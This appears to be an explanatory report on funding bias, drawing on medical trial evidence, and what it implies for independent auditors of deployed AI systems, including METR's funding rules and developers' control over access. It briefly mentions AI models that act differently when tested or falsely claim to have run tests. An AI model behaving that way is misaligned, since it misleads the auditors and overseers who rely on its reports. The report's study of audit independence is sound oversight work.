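# What funding-bias evidence implies for independent post-deployment AI auditors

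## Who checks AI systems after release, and what do they depend on?

A post-deployment auditor is an outside person or organisation that tests or monitors an AI system already in use and reports on its behaviour. It may be a nonprofit research group, an assurance firm, a government institute, a university team or a newspaper. Many auditors still need something from the company that built the system, such as a fee, an account with generous limits or usage records, and the company can usually withdraw it.

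That dependence raises the problem of funding bias, a systematic tilt in a study's design, results or conclusions towards the interests of whoever pays for it. Researchers have measured funding bias in medicine and looked for its equivalents in other kinds of auditing, but nobody has yet measured it across a large sample of AI audits. Much of what people believe about the independence of AI auditors is therefore inferred from other fields, with support from a few well-documented cases.

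### What counts as an audit after release

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more strictly, for rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information. It applies the term to "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. The paper concluded in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing by that standard did not yet exist. The wider definition has to include work such as a reporter's tests of a product through a paid subscription, because most outside assessment of AI systems still relies on public information and public products.

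A company's own monitoring differs from an independent audit because its staff report to an employer with a product to sell, although they can watch logs that no outsider sees and may be very good at it. Testing before release also involves outsiders, but it assesses whether a model is fit to ship. An incident investigation starts with a known event and works back to the causes. An auditor of a system in use often has no such event to start from and must decide what to look for, which leaves considerable room for bias.

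One organisation may do several of these jobs. An example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. METR's *Updates* for the second half of 2026 include a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Senate testimony on an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, and a stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that, for risks from models pursuing unintended goals, periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than examining one model on the day it is released.

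Continuing to check AI systems after release is useful because developers change them all the time, through further training, new product features or cheaper ways of running the same model. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Most outside assessments are still one-off. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent external evaluation that continues once a model is on the market, provided they can find qualified assessors.

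### Money, access and data

Thorough audits are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and takes from several weeks to a few months. The next level might cost $1 million or more. The top two, with continuous access and specialised technical verification, could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these are loose estimates. Even so, few university groups or newsrooms could regularly afford such audits, which leaves donors, governments and the developers themselves to pay for them.

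A developer that pays for an audit seldom needs to cancel the contract to put pressure on the auditor, because it can hire someone else next year. A rule that the fee must not depend on the result is sensible but does not go far enough, because the auditor may still believe that the next job depends on the result.

Access means being able to run the system. The most basic form is an ordinary customer account. An auditor may also want higher query limits, or a version of the model without its usual safeguards, to see what the system could do if they failed. The developer can close the account, lower the limits or withhold access to the next model. Access can also fail without anyone intending to obstruct the audit. Brundage and colleagues describe providers switching to weaker versions of a model under heavy load, without notice, and updating a model halfway through an evaluation, so that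 the earlier results no longer hold. An auditor may be unable to tell from outside whether a problem is technical or deliberate.

Data covers everything the auditor cannot produce by querying the model: records of real use, incident reports, training documents, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. For systems already in use, this may well be the hardest input to replace. An auditor can invent test conversations, but only the developer knows what happened in the real ones. The developer can refuse to hand records over, stop supplying them, or share only a selection. The auditor will know about a refusal but may not notice a selection, because it has no list of what the developer left out.

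Free computing is partly a form of funding and partly a form of access. Developers charge for model use by the token, a small chunk of text, and extensive testing uses a great many tokens. A developer that waives the charge gives the auditor something that would normally cost money, without transferring any money.

### Four terms

Funding can bias a study even when no one lies. Suppose the maker of a chatbot for teenagers pays for a safety study, and the researchers measure how often the chatbot swears but not how it answers a user who talks about self-harm. Every number in the study could be correct, and the study could still make the chatbot look safer than it is.

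A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge impartially also stands to gain or lose from the judgement. It makes such a tilt likely, but can exist without one. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron before its collapse. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit put the consulting income at risk as well as the audit fee. Reading contracts can establish a conflict of interest, but establishing funding bias requires comparing work that interested parties paid for with similar work that they did not.

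With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and see its outputs. For example, the auditor can submit the same rental application under two different names and compare the advice that comes back. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's internal workings: its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while handling a particular input. The auditor could then look for internal signs that the model treats a test differently from ordinary use, which its answers alone might never reveal.

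Intermediate access, often called gray-box access, might include the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Company documents and logs are a separate category, because an auditor with full access to the weights still could not see how customers had used the product. At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few have since gained much deeper access, including METR, which examined unreleased models at four companies for a risk report that spring.

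### The kinds of auditor and who pays them

The specialised workforce is small. Brundage and colleagues guess that the nonprofits and government institutes that assess frontier AI safety have a few hundred full-time staff between them. Their survey is the fullest available, but some of them work for METR, the evaluator Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions or an AI insurer. Several of these organisations would gain from a larger market for audits.

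AI assessment organisations get most of their income from philanthropy and payments from AI companies, in proportions that vary by organisation. Nonprofit status alone is therefore a poor guide to who funds an organisation. A nonprofit can charge the developers it examines, and one that refuses money from AI companies may still accept donations from their employees.

Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that it had raised $7.5 million, and that its donors included an AI insurance company and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI is a think tank and does not intend to conduct audits, so these gifts do not create the conflict they would create for an auditor. But it wants to shape the standards that auditors will work to, and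 its donors may have views about what those standards should be.

Commercial assessors charge the companies they assess. They have long examined information security, and several now also sell AI assurance. Losing one AI developer would hurt a firm with thousands of customers but not ruin it. A specialist firm depends more on each client. Under a common benchmark in other fields, a client threatens an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only six frontier developers and charged each the same would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each one.

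Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year by Brundage and colleagues' count; its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially less. Although a minister can cut these budgets and a developer can't, the institutes still depend on developers for access, because developers have mostly taken part in their tests voluntarily.

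Academics typically draw a university salary and pay for their projects with grants from public bodies, foundations and sometimes technology companies. Journalists work for employers funded by subscribers, advertisers or donors, and some publishers also license their archives to AI developers. Both groups do much of their testing through the same products as everyone else, which makes them hard to shut out completely but limits what they can see. A developer can still suspend an account for breaking its terms of use, and some kinds of security testing are difficult without breaking them.

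### METR's funding rules

METR has gone further than most in separating its income from the companies it studies. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in late 2023. Donations provide most of its income, and it says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and several funds that pool donations. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical assistance to the European AI Office.

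METR's *Why donate?* extends the ban to individuals, ruling out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. An employee therefore cannot direct someone else's money to METR either.

The rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. If METR had come near that high limit, a falling-out with the labs' staff could have closed much of the organisation.

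METR can now afford to be strict. In November 2025 it sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in the coming year, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

Free model use is the large exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR describes the free tokens as "significant" but does not give their value. elizabethbarnes listed free access among the reasons METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and added that several labs supplied it continuously, even when no particular evaluation was under way.

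If a lab stopped providing the free tokens, METR could presumably buy use of the public models at the normal price, and its $71 million in commitments makes that loss somewhat less of a threat. But donors cannot buy it an unreleased model or a company's internal records. In an older post, METR said that developers had given it non-public access and computing credits but had made no formal commitments to continue the access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise. The funding rules therefore address one kind of dependence but leave access dependence, the reliance on things the audited company can withdraw, largely unchanged.

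METR's donors also have interests of their own. Its stated mission is to provide evidence that helps the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and many of its supporters probably already take that danger seriously. If their money biased METR's work, the bias would probably be towards finding risk, but no one has measured whether such a bias exists. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the remaining ones in its reports on companies.

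### The deadline at the end of December 2026

These questions have become urgent because six AI companies now have a deadline for hiring an external auditor. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the White House's announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire one "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, under an accord they signed in September. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

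The accord also doesn't say who may do the work. It does not define a qualified assessor or independence, or explain how to handle a conflict of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the complaint is accurate. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another commercial auditor worries that firms that do the work properly will lose business to firms that don't.

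Six companies are therefore choosing their own auditors, within weeks and with few rules. The contracts will determine what each auditor may see, what it may publish and whether it can expect to be hired again. Developers have generally kept such terms confidential.

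## Do studies paid for by a company favour that company?

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a company pays to have its own product assessed. Journals have published thousands of clinical trials, most of which name their funder, so researchers can compare how often company-funded trials and other trials favour the product. On average, company-funded trials favour the company's product more often. Researchers have more difficulty establishing how much of that difference is bias, because companies also choose which products to test.

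*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) pooled 18 comparisons of this kind and found that the odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor were about four times as high in company-funded research. The fullest count since then is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that compiles medical evidence. It is still the latest edition, although its searches ended in 2015.

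### What the Cochrane review counted

Lundh and colleagues found 75 papers that had each grouped a set of drug or device studies by sponsor and compared the groups. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, reports that these papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Where papers had measured the same thing, Lundh and colleagues pooled the results into a risk ratio.

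*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed animal experiments on statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Of the 19 studies with industry sponsorship, 18 (94.7 per cent) reached a conclusion that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 studies without it (75 per cent). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a risk ratio of 1.26, meaning the sponsored studies were 26 per cent more likely to favour the drug. The estimate is rough because there were so few studies. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.99 to 1.60. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference.

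The same counts give a much larger odds ratio of 6, since the sponsored studies split 18 to 1 in favour of the drug and the others split 21 to 7, or 3 to 1. Odds ratios are far higher than risk ratios when favourable findings are common, so the fourfold odds of 2003 and the smaller risk ratios of 2017 are not evidence that the problem shrank.

Across 25 papers, Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results on whether a product works (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, 50 of those 64 would have been favourable anyway, and a reader could not tell from a single study whether sponsorship had changed its result.

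Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as independent ones to reach favourable overall conclusions, based on 29 papers. Lundh and colleagues also checked whether each study's conclusions agreed with its own results. Sponsored studies were 0.83 times as likely to show agreement (0.70 to 0.98). If the conclusions matched the results in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. This finding comes from only six papers, but it doesn't depend on whether sponsored studies tested better drugs, because it compares each study's conclusions with that study's results.

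The evidence on harms is very limited. Four papers gave a ratio of 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be anywhere from about a third less likely to report favourable safety results to almost three times as likely. The review's abstract describes the harms results as "similar", which seems to claim more than this evidence supports.

More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported results favouring the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding, a risk ratio of about 1.15. All these trials had some industry funding, so the comparison cannot show how trials without it fared.

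### Why standard quality checks did not explain the gap

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did no worse than others on the items reviewers normally check when they assess a trial's risk of bias. These items are whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and doctors were kept unaware of who got which treatment (blinding), whether too many patients dropped out, and whether researchers reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Sponsored studies reported satisfactory blinding more often. Lexchin and colleagues had similarly found in 2003 that, of 13 studies that looked at methods, none reported poorer quality in industry-funded work.

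These checks establish whether a trial answered its question fairly, but not whether the question was fair or whether the company ran other trials and didn't report them. A trial can score perfectly even if the sponsor chose a weak rival to compare with its drug. The checks also miss spin, which means conclusions worded more favourably than the results justify, because spin doesn't change the methods or the numbers. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists both the framing of questions and spin among the routes of influence identified by the Cochrane review's senior author, Lisa Bero, and her colleagues.

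Companies that sponsor trials also tend to control them. According to Sismondo, drug companies and their contractors design, organise, analyse and write up most company-sponsored trials, and 70 to 75 per cent of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms. Most of the sponsored trials in the Cochrane figures are probably of this kind, rather than independent academic research supported by a company grant. Sismondo concludes that reviewers should treat industry funding as a risk of bias in its own right. That warning seems reasonable, but reviewers cannot work out from an average of 1.27 how far to discount any particular trial.

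### Do companies simply back better drugs?

Company-funded trials could succeed more often even if everybody involved was honest, because companies and public funders may choose to test different things. A company with early data on ten compounds will presumably pay for large trials of the most promising ones. A public funder may care more about an open question, such as whether an old, cheap drug works as well as a new one. Sismondo also argues that industry funding must be what biases results, since other funders have no consistent reason to push them one way, but this doesn't follow if funders choose different trials. Lexchin and colleagues had already raised this possibility in 2003, as *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* recounts.

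Raw success rates offer some evidence that different funders choose different trials. *Randomised trials in context* describes an analysis by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl of 546 registered trials covering five classes of drug. The outcome was favourable in 85 per cent of trials sponsored by industry, 50 per cent of those sponsored by government, and 62 per cent of those sponsored by non-profits without any industry contribution. Neither the governments nor these non-profits had a drug to sell, yet their rates differ by 12 percentage points. Chance may explain some of that difference, but the choice of trials probably does too, and it could also explain part of the much larger gap between industry and government.

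Trial ethics put some limit on this explanation. Researchers are supposed to randomise patients only when they don't know which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. *Treatment Success in Cancer* sets out the hypothesis that investigators cannot predict the winner, and cites publicly sponsored American cancer trials in which 25 to 50 per cent of new treatments proved superior, depending on the measure. If companies can reliably pick winners, that could explain their results without bias, but they would also be asking some patients to accept a treatment the company expects to be worse. The paper acknowledges that its data could not distinguish between the competing hypotheses, and no simple count of wins by funder could do so while the funders were testing different drugs.

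### The same drugs under different sponsors

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials of Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. All the trials compared the same two drugs, so the difference cannot be explained by Wyeth having a better drug.

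Oostrom assembled 509 published, randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Together they had 1,215 treatment arms, which are groups of patients assigned to the same treatment. Oostrom counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's manufacturer or marketer funded the trial, had a link to one of its authors, or supplied the data.

Placebo trials of paroxetine, another antidepressant, are the easiest example of the method to follow. When paroxetine's maker was involved, 47 per cent of patients responded to the drug and 31 per cent to the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points for the drug. In the other trials, 25 per cent responded to paroxetine and 23 per cent to the placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo response first matters because the trials enrolled different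 patients, some of whom would have improved without the drug.

A regression applies the same logic to all the drug pairs at once:

efficacy = α + β × sponsored + γ × controls + (a term for this drug in this pair) + error

Efficacy here is usually measured relative to the placebo or, if there was none, to the least effective drug. "Sponsored" is 1 or 0, and the controls are the publication date and the type of psychiatric scale. Because each drug has a separate term for each pair it appears in, β reflects only differences between trials that compared the same two drugs.

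Oostrom estimates that a drug's relative efficacy was 0.17 standard deviations higher when its own maker was involved in the trial. Using standard deviations allows results measured on different scales to be combined. The average relative efficacy was 0.35, so the maker's involvement made a drug look about 50 per cent more effective. The drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in its trial, compared with an average likelihood of 39 per cent.

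Companies also selected more effective drugs to test and weaker rival drugs to compare them with. Both practices inflate the simple comparisons, but neither can explain an effect that remains when the drug and its rival stay the same. The effect was larger, at 0.25, when Oostrom compared only trials with different industry sponsors, which fits a financial explanation because each company wanted the opposite result. Between industry-funded and independent trials, it was 0.16.

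The estimate falls to 0.10 when larger trials count for more, and for antipsychotics alone it is not distinguishable from zero. Trials of the same pair could still differ in ways that the data don't record, such as how closely staff monitored patients. But the result barely changed when Oostrom controlled for dose, trial length and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness, and the effect remained when the sample was limited to trials published after the drugs' approval. This is the best evidence available that sponsorship changes the published findings about a drug, but it covers only one branch of medicine, in which doctors score symptoms by judgement.

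Oostrom attributes most of the effect to unpublished trials. Sponsored arms with better results were more likely to be published, but this link was weak among unsponsored arms. Adding the 77 known unpublished trials to the sample reduced the sponsorship effect by about 20 per cent. More trials are surely missing, because Oostrom had results for only 23 per cent of comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each known unpublished trial is counted as four, the reduction is about 50 per cent. If three trials are missing for every trial in the entire sample, and they resemble the known unpublished ones, it is about 90 per cent. Oostrom describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the range is too wide to support a precise figure.

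By contrast, the trial design features Oostrom could observe accounted for about 4 per cent of the effect, although the margin of error extends up to 45 per cent. If the publication explanation is broadly right, it also helps explain the Cochrane puzzle. Every published trial could be accurate even if the published record as a whole is misleading, so a reviewer checking those trials one at a time would find little wrong.

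The problem may be at least partly fixable. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 0.22 before that date and about 0.07 afterwards, though other transparency norms were changing in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. When an earlier edition of the Cochrane review appeared in 2012, Joel Lexchin told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that the changes of the previous decade "haven't made any difference". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the Cochrane figures pool old and new trials across all of medicine, whereas Oostrom could follow one field by date.

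### Reviewers reading the same literature

Reviews of existing research offer another way round the selection problem. Reviewers of the same drug can all read the same published trials, whoever pays them, so if company-funded reviews are more favourable, the company's choice of a better drug cannot be the reason.

Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, in *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, pooled studies covering 983 systematic reviews of drugs and 15 of devices. The estimated effects were similar whether or not the reviewers had financial conflicts of interest, but reviews by those with conflicts were almost twice as likely to conclude in the product's favour (risk ratio 1.96, interval 1.23 to 3.13). In *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, 40 per cent of the industry-supported reviews recommended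 the experimental drug without reservation, against 22 per cent of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but the paper cites an earlier comparison, closely matched for drug and disease, that found a significant one.

The most extreme case concerns tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with tobacco industry affiliations, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After controlling for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that only tobacco industry affiliation still predicted the conclusion.

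Even this does not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies could have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and supported them. The effect on readers of the reviews is much the same either way, but the remedy differs, because a rule against pressuring reviewers would not stop a company from hiring only reviewers who already agree with it.

### Nutrition

Research on food gives a less certain answer. Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, went through 775 reports and found 12 that compared industry-sponsored nutrition research with other work. Eight of these, covering 340 studies, looked at conclusions. Their pooled risk ratio was 1.31, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.72, which just includes no difference. This does not show that food companies have no influence, since the estimate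 is almost the same as the one for drugs but rests on less data.

There was little evidence on the results themselves. Two reports examined statistical significance, and neither found a link with sponsorship. One report examined effect sizes and found that industry-funded studies reported smaller harms from soft drinks. In the University of Sydney's *Full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016), Bero argues that results matter more than conclusions because the people who write systematic reviews and evidence-based guidelines use only the results. That is true of careful reviewers, but journalists and ministers are more likely to read the conclusions.

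Research on individual foods has shown larger gaps between industry-funded and other studies. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies with only industry funding reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with 7 of the 19 others.

Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, collected 500 studies of meat and health and classified each conclusion before looking up the authors' ties to industry. Of the 63 studies with meat industry funding, 47 had favourable conclusions and one had an unfavourable conclusion. Among independently funded studies, 10 per cent had favourable conclusions, which gives a risk ratio of about seven.

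The selection objection applies fully here. Teimouri and colleagues did not match studies by the question they asked. They counted a finding that meat adds to a diet's nutritional value as favourable, along with a finding that it does not increase cancer. If the industry mostly pays for nutrient studies while public funders pay for cancer research, there would be a large gap in favourable results even if no researcher slanted a conclusion. Nobody has yet done an analysis like Oostrom's work on antidepressants for food.

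### What carries over to AI audits

A drug trial compares a product with a rival or a placebo, but an AI audit usually tests a system against a standard, such as a limit on how often it may give dangerous advice. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2 per cent of test conversations. It passes if the limit is 3 per cent and fails if the limit is 1 per cent, so a developer with a say in the limit can change the verdict without changing any measurements.

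Bias is also harder to detect without a rival system for comparison. In the paroxetine trials, the placebo group showed how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. An audit of one system has no such group, so two auditors may report different failure rates for the same chatbot because one of them wrote harder questions. Auditors could partly make up for this by running several developers' models through the same test. Researchers could then check whether each developer's model did better with the auditor it paid than with auditors it had not paid.

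For these reasons, the figure of 1.27 should not be applied to AI audits, even as a rough guess. The company largely runs the typical sponsored drug trial itself, which makes the trial more like a developer's own published safety tests than like outside work by an evaluator such as METR, which takes no money from AI companies but relies on them for access. None of the medical studies above isolates the effect of depending on a company for access. The evidence on harms is also weak, and most AI safety audits are about harm. The tobacco and meat studies do concern harm and found very large gaps, but researchers picked those industries because they already suspected them.

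The gap between results and conclusions is more likely to carry over to AI audits, because it depends on how people describe their findings and not on anything peculiar to drugs. An auditor's summary can be more favourable than its tables, and a reader who has both can check. The failure of the quality checklists probably carries over too, because certifying that an auditor followed good procedures would not reveal who chose the questions or how many earlier reports the client kept private.

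Selection can bias AI audits too, at least while they are voluntary. A developer can commission audits only for the products it expects to do well, so good reports on those show little about its other products. Mandatory audits would remove most of that choice.

Sometimes, though, a company gains more from an accurate answer than a flattering one. In animal experiments on statins, industry-sponsored studies more often reached conclusions that favoured the drug, but studies without industry money estimated larger benefits. One plausible reason is that companies use these early experiments to decide whether to pay for human trials, and stand to lose a lot if the results exaggerate the benefits. An AI developer that wants to find faults before its customers do has a similar reason to pay for a tough audit and read it carefully. Its incentives change when the report will also go to regulators,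 customers or the press.

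## At which steps can a sponsor tilt a study or an audit?

A company that pays for a study can influence it at every stage, from the choice of question to the wording of the conclusions, and it rarely needs to falsify anything. Medical researchers have documented this influence at each stage, but the evidence is much stronger for unpublished drug trials, where they could compare journal articles with nearly complete government files, than for the choice of research questions, where they have mostly had to count the topics studied.

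Each stage has a counterpart in an AI audit. These analogies show where a developer could influence an auditor's work, but the medical figures don't measure how often developers do so.

### The question

Researchers can do excellent work on a question that suits their funder. Fabbri and colleagues classified research projects sponsored by the food industry and found that 40 per cent looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of problems such as obesity and diabetes, while 10 per cent looked at highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, found that papers funded by Coca-Cola similarly stressed exercise over sugar and calories. Exercise does matter to health, so every one of those papers could be accurate, but together they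 could still give a health minister a lopsided idea of what causes obesity.

Whether food companies choose different topics from other funders is less clear. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) compared the topics of industry-funded and other cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and found no statistically significant difference. But few of the studies disclosed food industry funding, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. It may also have counted some industry-funded studies among the others. Serôdio and colleagues found 38 researchers whom Coca-Cola had listed as funded but whose papers declared neither the company's money nor any conflict of interest.

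By analogy, a developer can influence an AI audit from the first step, the choice of which behaviours to test. The developer of a coding assistant might pay an auditor to check whether the assistant writes insecure code, but not whether it falsely claims to have run tests. Once the product is in use, the developer can also see from complaints and usage logs where the product is failing, and can steer the auditor towards those failures or away from them. An auditor without the logs would struggle to tell which the developer had done.

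### The comparator and the dose

Trials of the same two drugs often reach different, even opposite, conclusions depending on which manufacturer paid for them. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) took the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. They replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had paid for each trial then judged which drug came out ahead. The doctors agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts they picked the sponsor's drug.

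Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to look for reasons, and dosing was one of the main ones. Studies from the mid-1990s put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 milligrams a day. Above that, patients risked more movement-related side effects with no extra benefit. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its own trials, but its competitors consistently used higher doses, and some trials allowed as much as 12. Several trials dosed olanzapine too low, capping it at 15 milligrams although 20 was the most effective dose.

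These examples suggest, but don't prove, that dosing decided the results. Heres and colleagues describe most of the problems they found as subtle, and point out that only repeating a trial without the problem could show whether it had mattered. Oostrom also found that visible design features seemed to explain little of the sponsorship effect, which is another reason for caution.

A company can also avoid a difficult comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview that found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's products, or a different dose of the same drug.

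The analogous choice in an AI audit is the baseline, the model or version that the auditor compares the product with. A developer could truthfully announce that its new model gives 30 per cent fewer harmful answers than its last one, even if every competitor's model gives fewer still. The version tested also matters, because an audit of an expensive model may reveal little about what customers experience if most of them use a cheaper variant.

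In an AI audit, the closest equivalent of a dose is how hard the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of request once in every 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, an auditor who makes n of them has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ of seeing at least one dangerous answer, which is about 10 per cent for 10 attempts and 95 per cent for 300. An auditor who stops at 10 will usually report a clean result, and do so accurately. A developer could therefore get a more favourable report by paying for fewer days of work or limiting the number of queries.

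Heres and colleagues suggest that companies running a trial ask the rival manufacturer how to dose its drug, since it knows the drug best. This idea doesn't transfer neatly to AI safety audits, because the developer probably knows best how to get the most out of its model but benefits when the auditor gets less out of it. The equivalent of the rival manufacturer would be someone who gains from finding failures.

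### The outcomes measured

Researchers choose what to measure before they collect any data, and a sponsor that already knows its product can often predict which measures will make it look good. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial focused on weight gain. If doctors already know that the sponsor's drug has little effect on weight and that the rival drug tends to increase it, the sponsor is almost certain to win, and doctors learn very little from the trial. They also found reports that lacked information on very likely side effects, such as sedation and weight gain with olanzapine. These examples don't show how often this happens, and the evidence on this step is weaker than the evidence on what happens after the results are in.

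Sponsors can also influence how good a result has to be to count as a success. Some trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, so researchers must decide in advance how much worse is acceptable. Heres and colleagues criticise trials that require the new drug to keep just over 60 per cent of the existing drug's effect. If the existing drug lowers a symptom score by 20 points, the new one could pass even if the data were compatible with a reduction of only 12 or 13.

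The counterpart in an AI audit is the choice of metric. Suppose an auditor reviews 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and finds that it responded badly in 200 of them, a failure rate of 2 per cent. If 500 of the conversations were with people who mentioned self-harm, and 100 of the failures occurred there, the failure rate in those conversations is 20 per cent. Both figures are correct, and a developer that can choose between them would presumably prefer the 2 per cent figure.

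A lenient threshold can do more damage when a product changes often. Each new version might, for example, pass its audit if its failure rate is no more than 10 per cent higher than the previous version's. After five versions that each use the whole allowance, the failure rate would be 61 per cent higher than at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), and the product would have passed every audit.

### The outcomes reported

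Selective reporting means publishing some of the measured outcomes and leaving out others because of what they show. Outsiders can rarely prove it, because they don't know what the researchers measured. The epilepsy drug gabapentin is an exception, because lawsuits forced its makers, Parke-Davis and later Pfizer, to hand over internal documents. The companies had sponsored trials of the drug for migraine, bipolar disorder and several kinds of pain, uses that regulators had not approved at the time.

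Before a trial starts, researchers write a protocol that names its primary outcome, the main measure by which they will judge whether the drug worked. In a 2009 study summarised by NEJM Clinician, Vedula and colleagues compared internal documents on the gabapentin trials with 12 published reports. In eight of the reports, the primary outcome differed from the one planned. The protocols for the published trials named 21 primary outcomes in total, of which the reports omitted six and demoted four to secondary outcomes. The reports listed 28 primary outcomes, 12 of them new.

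Switching outcomes matters because a drug that does nothing can look effective by chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a drug with no effect would produce one at least that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes for such a drug, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Naming one primary outcome in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever one looks significant afterwards.

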